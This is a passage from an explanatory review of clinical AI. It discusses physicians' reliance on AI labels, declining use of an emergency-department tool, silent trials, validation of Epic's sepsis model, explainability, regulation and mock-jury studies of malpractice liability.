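| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments and ended up believing that the drug worked better for the "highly sensitive" group. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug was moderately effective.

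In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment choices helped make the labels look right. At the average rates in the table, a physician would treat about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. About 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would recover. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to leave out the untreated patients and compare recovery among the treated ones, which was 70% under either label.

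That explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, because 70% of patients in each group recovered whether or not the physician treated them. The physicians may have been counting successes, since they would have seen about 16 recoveries after treatment in the "highly sensitive" group and eight in the other. The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are also close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may therefore have rated how often patients got better on the drug and ignored how often they got better without it.

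Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians struggled to learn from the evidence. That is a fair conclusion from the second experiment, but the first is less clear. A physician who treated 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other would see recovery rates at least ten points apart about half the time by chance. So a physician who reasonably trusted the labels at the start could still believe in a small difference at the end. The researchers asked for ratings only once, so nobody knows how much the physicians' beliefs had changed.

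The researchers acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or about whether anyone had tested the AI, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The experiments also had no group that received labels from a human source, so they can't show that labels were more persuasive because they came from an AI. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among members of the public.

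In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable, or who had a more positive attitude to AI, did not follow the labels significantly more than other physicians did. The second experiment did not include these questions. A hospital that surveyed its doctors' trust might therefore have failed to identify which of them were relying on a bad classification.

### A tool that doctors stopped opening

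Clinicians can learn from a tool's advice only if they see it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. Researchers followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the tool.

Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study, even though experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and the researchers found no adverse events. Use also fell within shifts, with the odds that a doctor would open the tool dropping by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%) for each extra hour at work. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

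Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue and to software that added work. Both are plausible, but the odds ratio shows only that use fell with time on shift. Later hours may have been busier, or doctors may have been handling patients they had already assessed with the tool. The fall over four weeks could reflect fading novelty, or doctors learning that the tool's output, even when appropriate, seldom added anything to what they already planned to do.

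Some of the decline in use may have been good judgement. The odds of using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that doctors were choosing where it was worth the effort. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, so there is no sign that stays were shorter in the unit with the tool. The study gives little reason to think that the doctors stopped trusting the tool, and a hospital that measured trust by how often doctors used it could draw the wrong conclusion.

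### Silent trials

Hospitals can collect outcomes that individual clinicians never see, and they can start before anyone acts on the tool's advice. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the software makes predictions for real patients, but staff don't see them. The hospital later compares the predictions with what happened. The predictions can't have changed the outcomes, because nobody acted on them.

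Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this with a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. The team ran the model on 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024 and checked its performance each month. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS team ran a chest X-ray tool in the same way and used the results to choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety documents.

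A silent trial still needs an outcome that measures the condition the model is meant to predict. The kidney model in *The silent trial* (2022) predicted obstruction in children, and the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery. But surgeons differ over when to operate, and families over whether to agree. A model can therefore score well by predicting surgeons' habits, and two hospitals with identical patients could get different results.

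Silent trials also don't test how clinicians respond to a tool. A trial can show how many alerts a ward would receive and how many would be right, but not whether nurses would act on the right ones. *AI as an intervention* argues that hospitals should judge a tool, like a treatment, by whether patients do better, and treats the silent trial as a step towards a randomised one. Current practice lags behind this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites work that found no formal guidance for silent evaluation in healthcare. The review also found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire the models they use.

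### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented example of the need for local testing is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an electronic health record software company. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites outside research in which the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

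The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version scored between 0.47 and 0.83 across outside tests, so it did slightly worse than guessing in at least one of them.

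Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons why outside results differed from Epic's own. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could be scored as predicting something the doctor had already noticed.

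Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a different type that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the alert cut-off in each system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Cut-off score | AUROC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
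|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

This time the results matched the AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But a nurse could not judge from an AUROC how seriously to take an alert. About three in four alerts were false at the best site, and seven in eight were false at Michigan. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a smaller share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth.

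The same score also means different things in different places. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of cases, and would have caught fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37. A doctor who moved between the two would have to relearn what a score of 30 means.

The 60% figure leaves out some patients with sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if a routine blood count wasn't ready, and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave usable warning for about 42% of all sepsis cases there. Many of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

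All four systems kept the old version running silently after they switched, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. Monitoring any update this way takes few resources. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

### Whether a well-tested tool needs to give reasons

Explanations may seem unnecessary if a hospital has measured how often a tool is right. Afroogh and colleagues take roughly this view, preferring testing and certification to explanations. Experiments partly support them, since heatmaps and feature scores have seldom helped clinicians reject wrong advice.

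*Augmentation or erosion?* supports the opposing argument, that a clinician has to be able to contest a recommendation and defend a decision to a patient, a colleague or a court. It recommends that clinicians be able to give reasons for accepting or rejecting advice other than that the system produced it, and that they record those reasons.

Suppose a tool that is right for 90% of patients advises against moving a woman to intensive care, and her daughter objects. The 90% describes the tool's record with other people, but the daughter wants to know whether it took this morning's blood test into account. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) raises the same problem: a recommendation can be plausible but rest on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check.

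A validation study cannot settle that question for one patient, but settling it does not require a full account of the model's reasoning. A dated list of the inputs would show that this morning's result is missing. The doctor can then give the daughter clinical reasons for or against the move, which do not have to be the model's reasons. The second camp can therefore get much of what it wants without faithful explanations, which are the hardest kind to produce.

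Relying on validation alone also makes sense only if the results stay true. The Epic figures varied between hospitals and between versions, and a hospital that tested the tool last year may have different patients now. Between tests, an odd explanation could be the first sign of a fault. The Michigan trial of biased models suggests that clinicians would often miss that sign, which is another reason for hospitals to review explanations in batches.

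When a patient is choosing a treatment, a validated prediction can show how likely a drug is to extend life, but not whether the extra months are worth the side effects. The doctor and patient would need reasons even if the model were more accurate, because they are weighing the patient's own priorities.

### Who has to supply the figures

Clinicians need a tool's accuracy figures to calibrate their trust in it. One proposal is a model facts label, a short summary based on the nutrition labels on food. It would state what the tool is for, which patients it was tested on, how often it is right and when not to use it. For the sepsis model at Michigan, the most useful line would be that about one flagged patient in eight develops sepsis. The vendor, Epic, could not give every customer that figure, because at Emory it is one in four. Epic can supply the form and its own test results, but each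 hospital has to add its local numbers.

US device law gives vendors a motive to show the reasons for their software's advice, because one condition for avoiding regulation as a medical device is that professionals can independently review those reasons. But a professional who has reviewed the basis for a sepsis alert still doesn't know how many such alerts are false.

The EU's AI Act requires both kinds of information. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk systems must state the accuracy that users can expect and the known circumstances that may affect it. Article 14, which also addresses automation bias, requires a design that lets the people in charge interpret the output and override it. For AI in medical devices, the Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties only from August 2027. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, most physicians followed the AI even though they were free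 to override it and had the evidence against it on the screen, which suggests that the design required by Article 14 may not stop clinicians from following wrong advice.

Bettelheim reports that the US FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework, though the agency has authority only over software that counts as a medical device. Hospitals generally want vendors to monitor performance, because faults are hard to find in models they can't inspect. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that ignore how risky a product is. The AMA is calling for laws that would make AI companies disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

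### How juries judge a doctor who overrules AI

The law can also affect reliance directly, by making some mistakes legally riskier for the doctor than others. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports on a mock-jury study led by Brown University researchers and published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each version.

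| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version. The share of people siding with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI, but it was not significantly lower than with no AI when the AI had also missed it.

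Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist, and it helped much more in the brain-bleed case. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, told Brown University that people may think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect" until they hear otherwise. The participants may also have reasoned well. A radiologist has good grounds to doubt a positive result if half of the AI's positives are false alarms, and a bleed missed by an AI that rarely misses anything was probably hard to see.

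This could distort how radiologists rely on AI. Suppose an AI flags 100 head scans and 50 of the flags are false alarms. A careful radiologist dismisses 40 of the false alarms but also mistakenly dismisses one real bleed. The radiologist gets no legal credit for sparing 40 patients further tests, but the patient with the missed bleed may sue, and the AI's flag will be evidence. The safest way to avoid being sued is to follow up all 100 flags, however unreliable the AI is. Bernstein calls this defensive medicine and worries about its cost and the anxiety it causes.

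In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI, and 20 said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. Only 13 thought the tool improved care.

#### Choosing a treatment

The mock-jury study concerned missed diagnoses. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) studied a treatment decision with 2,808 people in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while American juries decide for themselves.

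All participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on chemotherapy dose. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made that decision. Grouping the results by the dose the patient received separates the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of departing from standard care.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US public | German physicians | German public |
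|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Different dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Different dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Within each pair, the patient received the same kind of dose and was harmed, and participants rated the doctor as more reasonable if the AI had agreed. The difference was significant for both doses among the US public, for the nonstandard dose among German physicians and for the standard dose among the German public. No difference exceeded one point, and participants were answering a survey rather than reaching a verdict. The AI's agreement still improved the doctor's ratings, although participants had no figures on how often the AI was right.

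#### Ways to reduce the pressure

Doctors may be better protected in court if they record a first judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which members of the Brown team and others used the brain-bleed case again, with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. Recording the first judgement also gives a hospital better data on reliance, but it requires a second reading each time.

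*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. The review warns, as the Jordanian cardiologist did, that a clinician may be held responsible either way. Bettelheim writes that the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful-death case because its licence left final decisions to doctors.

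The AMA wants to shift that burden. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) covers an AMA brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. In November 2026, the association called for laws to shield physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants hospitals and others that require the use of a particular tool to be held responsible for harm caused by its errors.

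Such legal protection would be fair to a doctor who could not check a tool's inputs. But it seems to cover a doctor who follows bad advice and not one who rejects good advice, as the radiologist did in the mock cases where the AI had found the abnormality. The AI was right in those cases, so no product had injured anyone. If the law protected only doctors who follow AI, they would have another reason to follow a tool whatever its error rate. A law that also protected doctors who record a sound clinical reason for disagreeing would avoid this.
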